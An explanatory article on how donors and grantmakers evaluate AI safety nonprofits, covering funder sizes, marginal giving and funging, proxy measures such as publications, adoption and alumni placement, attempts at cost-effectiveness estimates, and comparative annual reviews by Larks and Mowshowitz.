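# How donors and grantmakers evaluate AI safety organizations

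## Who funds AI safety work and what they need to know

AI safety organizations, most of them nonprofits, do technical research, policy work, advocacy or training meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most rely on grants and donations. Donors, and the grantmakers who allocate other people's money, want to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can measure that chance before or after a grant. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and to a small circle of private donors. They point out that some of the harms lie in the future and cannot be studied, so donors get little useful feedback on whether their strategy works.

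The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists almost ninety grants and gives a good idea of who asks for money. The recommendations include $548,000 for METR, which tests what AI models can do; $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; and $289,000 for MATS, which trains new researchers. The list also includes advocacy groups, university labs, a centre that supports journalism about AI, and individuals such as the researcher John Wentworth ($258,000). The amounts range from $15,950 to about $2 million (for the AI Futures Project). A few recipients work mainly on biological risks rather than AI safety.

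### The funders and their sizes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, is by far the largest established funder. It was built around the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. When Coefficient Giving announced its new name, it said it wanted to serve many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can join, and invited anyone who plans to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Across all its causes, it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that by the time of the announcement.

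Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown fast. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of a panel of judges. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises very rich donors, but also runs its own funds. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, has a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) describes five AI grants, from $63,000 to $500,000. Manifund is an open platform where people make grants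 at their own discretion, using a budget from a larger donor. EA Funds pools donations of any size. Its Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. In 2026, EA Funds announced that this fund is closing and that a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with about $1 million.

AI companies pay for some of this work too. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies set up together in late 2023, has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may become one of the biggest funders in 2026,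 according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The bulletin, a digest of public figures and best guesses from the summer of 2026, is also the source of several of the sums below.

| Funder | Latest annual sum | Expected for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M (2025) | over $1B | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M (2025) | $350M | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
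| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9M (2025) | $20–40M | Survival and Flourishing Fund; *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M (2025) | $100M | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (2025) | $20M | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Manifund | $6M (2025) | $6M | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3M (a guess at the recent rate) | closing | *AI safety funder bulletin*; EA Funds |
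| Founders Pledge, AI grants only | over $1M (first half of 2026) | no figure | Founders Pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | none (2025) | $250M | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

These numbers are approximate. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of all public grants from two funds. Its 2026 figure for Longview is double what Longview's website added between the new year and June. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the 2025 figure at "over $50 million", probably because the year had not yet ended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total includes $9.7 million that Tallinn pays only if other donors give first. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with no row for individuals who give directly.

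### What a $50,000 gift changes

Most of the reasoning in this field rests on a few ideas, which one invented example can illustrate. Harbor Evals is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its plan for next year costs $1 million, and it has $900,000. A large fund likes Harbor and has privately decided to fill whatever gap remains. A donor who doesn't know this gives $50,000.

The $900,000 Harbor already has pays for the staff whose reports earned Harbor its reputation. The donor's $50,000 would be a marginal donation, meaning money added to that budget, and might cover a third of a new engineer's salary. Dividing Harbor's past achievements by its past budget gives the value of the average dollar, which may be far higher than the value of the next one.

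Room for more funding is the amount an organization can take before an extra dollar buys much less. Harbor needs $100,000 to complete its plan and could usefully spend another $200,000 on computing time, so its room for more funding is $300,000. Most of any money given beyond that would go unspent.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the gift, including whether someone else would have paid. The fund gives Harbor $100,000 without the donor's gift and $50,000 with it. Harbor ends up with $1 million and hires the same engineer either way, so the donor has changed nothing at Harbor.

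She has still changed something. The fund has $50,000 left over and spends it on the next grant in its queue, say a training course. The donor thinks she paid for model testing; in effect she paid for the course. This displacement of one donor's gift by another's is called funging, from "fungible". If *f* is the share of her gift that the fund claws back by giving less, *v_H* the value of an extra dollar at Harbor and *v_F* the value of a dollar in the fund's next-best grant, then each dollar she gives is worth:

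(1 − *f*) × *v_H* + *f* × *v_F*

In the story, *f* is 1, so Harbor's merits don't affect the value of her gift. Suppose instead that the fund cuts its grant by 70 cents for every dollar she gives, that a dollar at Harbor is worth 10 units of whatever she cares about, and that a dollar for the course is worth 6. Her dollar is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 units, so funging doesn't make a gift worthless. She loses fairly little if she trusts the fund's taste, but she can lose nearly all of the gift's value if she chose Harbor because she thinks the fund backs the wrong things.

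In practice, *f* depends on another funder's private plans. The donor can ask about them. She can also wait until the fund has paid and Harbor's plan is fully funded, and then pay for the computing time, though the fund may notice the extra money and trim next year's grant. Funders have tried to make this easier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommended funding beyond what Tallinn provided, which is about as close as an outsider gets to a public list of funding gaps. For people with more than $100,000 to give, Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* promises a selection that includes projects the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full.

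Under his matching pledges, Tallinn gives more when others give, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each outside dollar, up to a limit. That looks like the opposite of funging, in which a funder gives less because others give more. How much a match adds still depends on what he would do with the unclaimed money, since he might well give it to something just as good.

Real cases are less clear-cut than Harbor. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge directed another $500,000 to a FAR.AI team building tests of whether AI models manipulate people. This was less than 2% of the previous year's commitments, which raises the question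 of whether it added anything. Founders Pledge argued that European regulators needed the tests before new powers took effect in August 2026, and that the groups building them needed money before then. This is a decent argument, because money from another funder would have come too late if it arrived in the autumn, but it does not settle whether FAR.AI could have moved some of its $30 million to the same team.

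Before the grant, the donor can only estimate Harbor's chances, perhaps one in five that a regulator adopts its tests. Afterwards she knows whether that happened. If it didn't, the gift may still have been a good bet, and if it did, the regulator might have adopted someone else's tests anyway. One result is therefore weak evidence about her judgement, especially in early-stage funding, where EA Funds expects most grants to return little or nothing and a rare success to make up for the rest. Even if the tests are adopted, she can't observe how much risk they removed. For causes like this one, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates of single grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other.

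### The Anthropic money

These questions have become urgent because a lot of new money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 on November 18, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23.

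Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which an Associated Press story carried by KSL valued at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge is not binding, and Anthropic describes it in its filing as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A lock-up also bars the co-founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes values the stake at about $74 billion, based on the November 23 share price. Anthropic has given no timetable for spending it and has not yet fully explained how it will govern the fund.

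About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the pledges were worth $23 billion and the match $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, some of the shares will sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. The Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion on November 23, not counting the co-founders.

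Nobody has a credible figure for how much of this will reach AI safety organizations, but even a small share would change the field. One percent of $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, more than the bulletin's estimate of what Coefficient Giving will give to AI safety in all of 2026.

There are reasons to expect a substantial share of donations from AI wealth to go to AI safety. In early 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described the staff's many ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded AI safety. It also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that review AI companies from outside. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that AI wealth could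 add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving and, according to EA Funds, expects much of the early spending to go towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

Anthropic's own gifts so far include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's employees may choose quite different causes for their own donations.

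For a donor with $50,000 today, the expected wave of new funding both strengthens and weakens the case for giving now. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued in late 2025 that a dollar is worth more now if large sums will reach the same charities next year. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money that arrives early does more than money that arrives in two years. But each new large funder also makes it more likely that someone else would have given Harbor the extra money anyway.

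The number of people checking grants has not obviously kept pace with the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 70 full-time staff on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, or about $14 million in expected 2026 grants per person, and two at the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. Coefficient Giving calls staff time its main constraint and has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Moving faster may well be right if time is short, but small donors who follow a large grant may be relying on less scrutiny than its size suggests.

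## Proxy measures when risk reduction cannot be observed

The hypothetical nonprofit Harbor Evals tries to make an AI catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, a donor learns almost nothing about whether Harbor helped. Suppose she thinks Harbor either cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% or made no difference. The chance of no catastrophe was 90.1% if Harbor helped and 90% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing no catastrophe should multiply her odds that Harbor helped by 90.1/90, or about 1.001.

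A training course pays off, if at all, only after its graduates have found jobs and done good work, which can take years. Several groups can also usually claim credit for the same success. For example, an AI company might delay a dangerous model because a grantee's test flagged it and the company's own safety team insisted on running the test. If both were necessary for the delay, each can claim all of it as its counterfactual effect, and the two claims add up to 200%. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, would give each of them half the credit, but it requires an estimate of what every combination of contributors would have achieved.

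### The chain from budget to risk

So evaluators use proxy measures, which are things they can observe in place of the risk reduction they can't. It helps to know whether a proxy measures inputs, outputs or uptake. Inputs, such as staff and budget, produce outputs, such as papers, tools and courses. Uptake occurs when AI companies, governments or other researchers use those outputs, which may then lower the risk. At Harbor, the $1 million budget is an input, the set of tests is an output, and a regulator's decision to require the tests is uptake.

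An organization can increase its inputs and outputs without helping anyone. Uptake, the use of its work by others, is harder to fake because it requires an outsider's cooperation, but it comes later and depends on luck and politics. Donors still have to argue that uptake lowers risk, and they usually rely on the organization's own theory of change, its account of how its work should lower risk. Expert opinion and other funders' support are second-hand evidence because they reflect someone else's assessment of the whole chain from inputs to lower risk.

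Most proxies get worse once money depends on them, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, pointed out that this is awkward for groups concerned with the far future, because they have deliberately chosen work whose results are hard to measure. A funder who rewards measurable results may push them back toward work that is easier to measure.

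### Seven proxies and how they fail

Publications are the easiest output to count. They show that a group finished some work, and citations show that other researchers noticed it. Mikolaj Kniejski, in *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, argued that citations are a good proxy for a paper's impact, at least when nobody has presented the paper to decision makers. But a group can raise its count by splitting one result into three papers, citing itself, or moving to a crowded topic. Counts can also credit the wrong organization. Sempere used readers' votes to estimate the output of LessWrong, a discussion site with a lot of AI safety research. He treated 100 votes on posts as worth two weeks of a researcher's time, so 40,000 votes in 2020 came to about 17 researcher-years, though the site had only about six staff. But employees of the Machine Intelligence Research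 Institute had written around a quarter of the most upvoted posts, and the institute's donors had already paid for their time.

Adoption of a tool is better evidence, because the user could have ignored it. Founders Pledge, explaining a 2026 grant for a public dashboard of AI test results, notes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the underlying schema. Nonprofits can inflate adoption by giving a free tool to anyone who will take it and counting them all as users, so it helps to ask what a user would lose if the tool vanished. Heavy use can even be a bad sign. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) criticised a $1,045,620 Open Philanthropy grant to Princeton University for a benchmark that measures how well AI agents do software engineering, objecting that grants in this programme went to professors who develop such agents.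 If the benchmark helps people build more capable agents, wide adoption would look like success but might raise the risk.

Policy mentions, such as testimony and citations in official documents, mostly measure an organization's access to policymakers. A think tank can collect them by courting friendly legislators or by asking for things a government already plans to do. Sempere reviewed seven pieces of testimony by team members of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In one, the witness said he worked for OpenAI, and in another, the witness gave his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. A simple count would have credited CSET with both. Sempere liked the testimony but couldn't tell whether any of it had changed policy. Real policy wins can also be short-lived. Founders Pledge warns that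 Britain's AI safety institutions, which took years to build, could disappear quickly as political support weakens.

Training programmes cite where their alumni work as evidence of impact. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and reports, as a preliminary result, that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. A programme can raise that figure by admitting people who would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* makes this point with one programme's own report, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have found another way into the field. Alumni surveys are also biased because people choose whether to answer. The 123 respondents in *Where do MATS alumni go?* were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

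Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, estimates that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The camp differs from the nine fellowships, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a placement rate could easily overstate a programme's effect several times over.

Experts may know things a donor can't find out, such as whether a group's results hold up. An organization can game expert judgement by supplying friendly referees, but that judgement is unreliable even without gaming. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants four years after they were made. Most of them used two methods, one that compares grants in pairs and one that arranges them in a tree around reference grants. In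 many cases, the two methods produced 90% ranges that did not overlap for the same person and grant. After an hour of discussion, the group's estimates mostly agreed. The researchers may have learned from each other, or some may have yielded to social pressure, and Sempere treats the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy.

Different circles of experts may not agree either. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, sorted organizations into tiers in *Where I am donating in 2024*. One reader replied that the ranking was negatively correlated with their own beliefs, which came largely from deferring to others.

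Evaluators of a new organization may have only the quality of its team to judge, and a team can easily be made to look stronger than it is. Sempere found that famous advisers sat on so many boards that having Elon Musk or the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser had become a weaker signal. Staff pages can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other catastrophic risks, listed nine core team members in 2021, but five mentioned other current affiliations, so its capacity was unclear.

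The last proxy is other funders' support. A big grant suggests that someone with better access has investigated the organization. Sempere relied on this for CSET, to which Open Philanthropy had given $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. He wrote that without that continued support, he would have been fairly unsure whether CSET was a comparatively good bet. Dickens, by contrast, put CSET among the groups he would not fund. Organizations can also play up a small grant from a famous funder, and when funders copy each other, several grants may reflect only one investigation.

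The lack of a grant can mislead donors too. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025) mentions Timaeus, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded only several months after Manifund had given it a start-up grant. A donor who assumed Open Philanthropy had rejected Timaeus because it had not yet funded the group would have missed an organization that Open Philanthropy later supported.

### Attempts to reach a number

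Sempere's 2021 review covers twelve organizations, several of them outside AI. He had hoped to estimate their impact much as GiveWell estimates what global health charities achieve per dollar, though with far more uncertainty, but he did not succeed. Instead, each entry lists the questions someone would have to answer to produce such an estimate, followed by tentative answers and usually a note on how sure he was. The review does not score the organizations on a common scale or rank them.

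His confidence varied a lot. He was very sure that a group working with British parliamentarians was cheap, at roughly $40,000 for one full-time employee. He said he was confused about the Center on Long-Term Risk, and wrote that his entry on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute arguably shouldn't exist because the institute was too large to assess quickly. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he counted about five researchers he considered aligned, four he was uncertain about and 14 he considered unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". He also published his past error rates, including two significant mistakes in a review of 24 grants and significant errors on at least three of ten posts in another review.

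Sempere came closest to a numerical estimate with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches emergency food for events such as nuclear war. The Alliance's own model gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar there does more good than an extra dollar spent on AI risk. With Sempere's inputs, the same type of model gave roughly 50%, which he endorsed. For a gift of $100 million, his inputs gave 15%, which he thought was too low.

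In the 2022 experiment he went further and estimated how much GovAI reduces existential risk. He assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before 2030, a 30% chance that someone builds it in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder in that case. GovAI then raises the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%. Sempere reported a reduction of 0.081%, or 8.1 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. But the inputs don't give that:

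0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 16 basis points

He seems to have multiplied by the starting 50% as well. He then replaced the single figures with ranges and reported 52 basis points. The ranges he printed have an average product of about 5 basis points, so the 52 looks like a decimal point error.

These slips matter less than the five-point improvement, which Sempere called the key number. He based it mostly on DeepMind hiring Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, as head of long-term strategy and governance. A risk estimate in basis points therefore depended largely on one hire. Sempere could imagine a better estimate of the improvement being anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%.

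Kniejski planned a more mechanical evaluation, modelled on Animal Charity Evaluators. He would collect data on papers, citations, grants and participant numbers, then compare organizations that share a theory of change, such as testing groups or training programmes. He wasn't sure how to handle governance. He asked for $500 to make a rough spreadsheet and up to $3,000 for a fuller version. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, and Austin Chen of Manifund offered small sums, although both worried that the job was harder than it looked. Chen also doubted that cost-effectiveness was a suitable measure for research and suggested publishing one worked example first. A couple of months later Kniejski dropped the plan because he had concluded that "no one knows what to do when it comes to technical research". The project raised nothing and seems to have produced no database or estimates.

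*'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a 20-hour project from May 2025, distinguishes "guarding" work, which develops checks to keep unsafe models from release, from "robustness" work, which makes the models safer. It identifies six groups that worked on robustness against superintelligent AI and were seeking donations, but its author was unsure how to rank them.

In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, did publish a ranking. Austin is Austin Chen, and Austin and Abramovitch acknowledged in Manifund's newsletter that it funds such videos and might fund more. They chose video because the data was easy to get, and measured quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

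(views × video length × share watched × *Q_a* × *Q_f* × *Q_m*) / cost

*Q_a* is the quality of the audience, normally between 0.1 and 100, with an average person at 1. *Q_f* is how well the video conveys an important message, normally between 0.01 and 10, with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, at 1. *Q_m* is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while YouTube adverts buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

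*Q_a* and *Q_f* can each vary a thousandfold within their normal ranges, so together they can change a score by a factor of a million. The supposedly hard data on viewing time and cost were also disputed. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators on the list, replied that the authors had undercounted his short videos' viewing time by an order of magnitude and had put his costs at $24,000 when he had used only $8,000 of his grant. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted data corrections in general but argued that the cost should be $26,000, to include the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid. Otherwise, he said, people could game the measure by not paying themselves for a while. With Trazzi's minutes and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120.

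Mox, a community space, soon used the measure to seek funding for a three-month fellowship for twenty new video makers, citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure describes existing channels, several of them run by experienced people, and a beginner's first videos may do much worse. Chen said in April 2026 that Manifund had no other estimates of this kind planned. A few months later, FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* instead forecast uptake for 18 proposals at different funding levels.

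### How weights change a ranking

Suppose a donor compares Harbor with a second invented group, Quarry Lab. Quarry publishes a lot of well-cited theory, while Harbor publishes little but two regulators use its tests. The donor scores each group from 0 to 10 on output and on uptake, then takes the weighted average *w* × output + (1 − *w*) × uptake, where *w* is the weight on output.

| | Output | Uptake | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
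|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Evals | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Quarry Lab | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Harbor scores higher when *w* is below 4/9 (about 0.44), and Quarry scores higher above that. Two donors who agree on every fact about both groups can therefore still give to different ones if they choose different values of *w*. The result also depends on how a donor defines uptake. If the donor counts university labs that use Quarry's theory, and so raises Quarry's uptake score from 4 to 6, Quarry leads by 6.9 to 6.8 even at *w* = 0.3.

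Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. A video that the channel Siliconversations made to get viewers to email their representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. A much more polished video from Rational Animations, made with the campaign group ControlAI, had 1.4 million views. From conversations with the people involved, Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails, though he gives no count. Ranking the two videos by emails instead of views would therefore probably reverse their order. Neither measure counts someone who changes career three years after watching.

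### Whether rough numbers help

Dickens, replying to Trazzi (2025) in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, conceded that anyone estimating cost-effectiveness in AI safety would have to make up some of the inputs, but he still thinks such estimates are underrated and that people should work harder to quantify their beliefs. One reason to agree with him is that other people can check a written model, which they can't do with a funder's hunch. The errors in Sempere's GovAI estimate are visible only because he published each step. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, ran the public code and asked where a tenfold difference in the write-up came from, because the code seemed to give an average of one. Rough numbers can also help funders catch gross waste. For example, a funder would need a good reason to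 support a video channel that delivers fewer minutes per dollar than an ordinary advert.

Readers disagree so much about the inputs that a single result can be close to meaningless. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also makes videos, has studied its own audience and still considers an hour of watching worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range for one input.

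Averaging many people's weights doesn't remove the problem. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used 50 responses from readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking. Respondents valued various goods relative to one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS. Based on the median answers, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. One commenter found this absurdly low for a government that can bind all the leading AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks ask for $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. A third thought the five points were too vaguely defined to argue about. None of this disagreement shows in the median, and Alexander recommended the results only as a very rough starting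 point.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an election can sharply cut the value of a group that works with one party. Neel Nanda, another participant in the discussion, suggested stating a worldview and then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if it is right. This seems the most sensible approach, because a donor can then skip the estimates built on assumptions she rejects.

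Rough estimates are also more useful for comparing organizations that do the same type of work than for comparing different types. An organization's value per dollar is its output per dollar, times the uptake per unit of output, times the risk reduction per unit of uptake. Nobody knows the last factor. But if Harbor and a rival both build tests for the same regulators, that factor is probably similar for both and cancels out when a donor divides one estimate by the other. It doesn't cancel out when the donor compares Harbor with a training course.

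## Annual reviews that compare organizations

A few people publish comparative reviews, in which one person surveys a year's work by many organizations of very different kinds, says where money should go, and explains why. A pseudonymous writer, Larks, published one on AI safety every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks had a background in institutional investment and compared the job to a securities analyst's. He worked mostly from public documents, plus a few questions by email, and hoped that putting many known facts side by side would give donors something new.

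### From reading to donating

Larks started by reading what each group had published that year, and wrote a short summary and some criticism of most papers. He largely ignored outreach because he couldn't tell whom to credit for the growing interest in AI safety, and because he thought progress depended on convincing AI researchers with good technical work. He judged papers by reading them rather than scoring them with a formula, which let him notice, for instance, that several 2017 papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were mainly clearer versions of older work. He considered these useful but less impressive than new results.

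Larks then compared each organization's work with its spending. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) spent about $117,000 and MIRI about $1.9 million, or 16 times as much. GCRI wrote so much on so little money that Larks gave to both. Output per dollar is only an average, though, and using it can favor volume. Adam Gleave, another GCRI donor, recommended that GCRI focus more on quality and less on quantity, which Larks found plausible.

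Next came reserves. Larks divided an organization's cash and pledged grants by its planned budget for the following year, which gives the number of years it could run without new donations. These are three of his 2021 cases:

| | Cash and pledges | Planned 2022 budget | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $30M | about $6M | about 5 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $11M | about $1.75M | about 6 |
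| GCRI | about $600,000 | about $350,000 | about 1.7 |

Larks was sceptical of charities that said they needed much more than 18 months of reserves. Money held in reserve could pay for work elsewhere, and a group that doesn't need its donors can ignore them. But months of reserves is a crude measure. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge relied on grants with fixed end dates, so Larks doubted that the figure was very informative in its case.

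Larks also considered whether others would do a group's work if the group didn't, though he didn't put a number on it. He gave little credit for safety work that companies had their own reasons to do, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. He gave more credit for MIRI's mathematics, which he thought almost nobody else would attempt, and less for safety research that also made AI more capable. By 2021, companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic were doing a growing share of the best work, but they had rich backers, so a small donor could add almost nothing.

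Larks based these judgements on a theory of how the field succeeds, which he called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts newcomers, and solve some of them, which earns the field prestige and attracts more people. He hoped that enough AI researchers would eventually care about safety to choose safer methods voluntarily, and his theory gave no role to politicians or voters.

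### MIRI, 2016 to 2021

Larks endorsed MIRI in 2016, largely because of *Logical Induction*, a paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The next year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one of its reviewers admired the same paper. Larks had already credited MIRI for the paper, so he didn't count it again in 2017. MIRI's year looked weak if he counted only finished papers, but much more productive if he included informal posts on its research forum. He decided to wait to credit the posts until MIRI wrote them up as papers. He still made a large donation to MIRI, which he saw as an irreplaceable long shot.

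In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results secret, and it published almost nothing that year. It had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve and planned to spend around $4.8 million in 2019. Larks found the secrecy "very awkward to deal with". He didn't want funders to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas, but a group that publishes nothing may have found nothing. He suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but he didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

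In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding the work down. Larks had given MIRI little credit for this secret research, so his opinion hardly changed. This supports his rule of mainly funding work he could see, though the rule would also have made him slow to notice if the secret research had succeeded.

By 2021 MIRI was spending around $7.5 million a year, about four times as much as in 2017. Large cryptocurrency donations had given it about five years of reserves, and it wasn't running a fundraiser, so small donors had little need to judge its research when deciding whether to give.

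### Larks's conclusions, and why he stopped

Larks admitted in 2017 that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He had subjectively weighed each group's productivity against its resources and donated accordingly. He wrote his choices in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, because he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first. The decoded text lists significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive.

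In 2021 he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, and his second choice would probably have been the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups. He didn't want anyone to treat this as a recommendation, because he had conflicts of interest that he couldn't disclose individually. Many of the groups with the best research were companies or had plenty of money, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate.

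Larks had also asked each organization which other one it would most like people to fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Some of them may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought this had little influence, since any one group could expect only a small share of the extra money. So although he had read a year's output from the whole field, he left the choice of which groups to fund to other grantmakers. One commenter wished he had also picked a favourite among the research groups, because larger funders could have learned from it.

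Larks later explained that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he couldn't tell how many people they helped. Forum readers voted for them, but also voted for posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him, sometimes years later, that the reviews had been useful, but they generally gave no figures. The highlight was a mention by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Austin Chen of Manifund offered to pay him retroactively or to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023. The offer makes sense if donors value such reviews, because otherwise everyone else benefits from one volunteer's unpaid work.

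### Mowshowitz's lists

*The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes organizations that he mostly encountered as a recommender, or judge, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In his first round, in 2021, he struggled to find enough good applicants. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) combines his findings from the 2024 round and the next, and adds some groups that hadn't applied. He worked well over the required hours but didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

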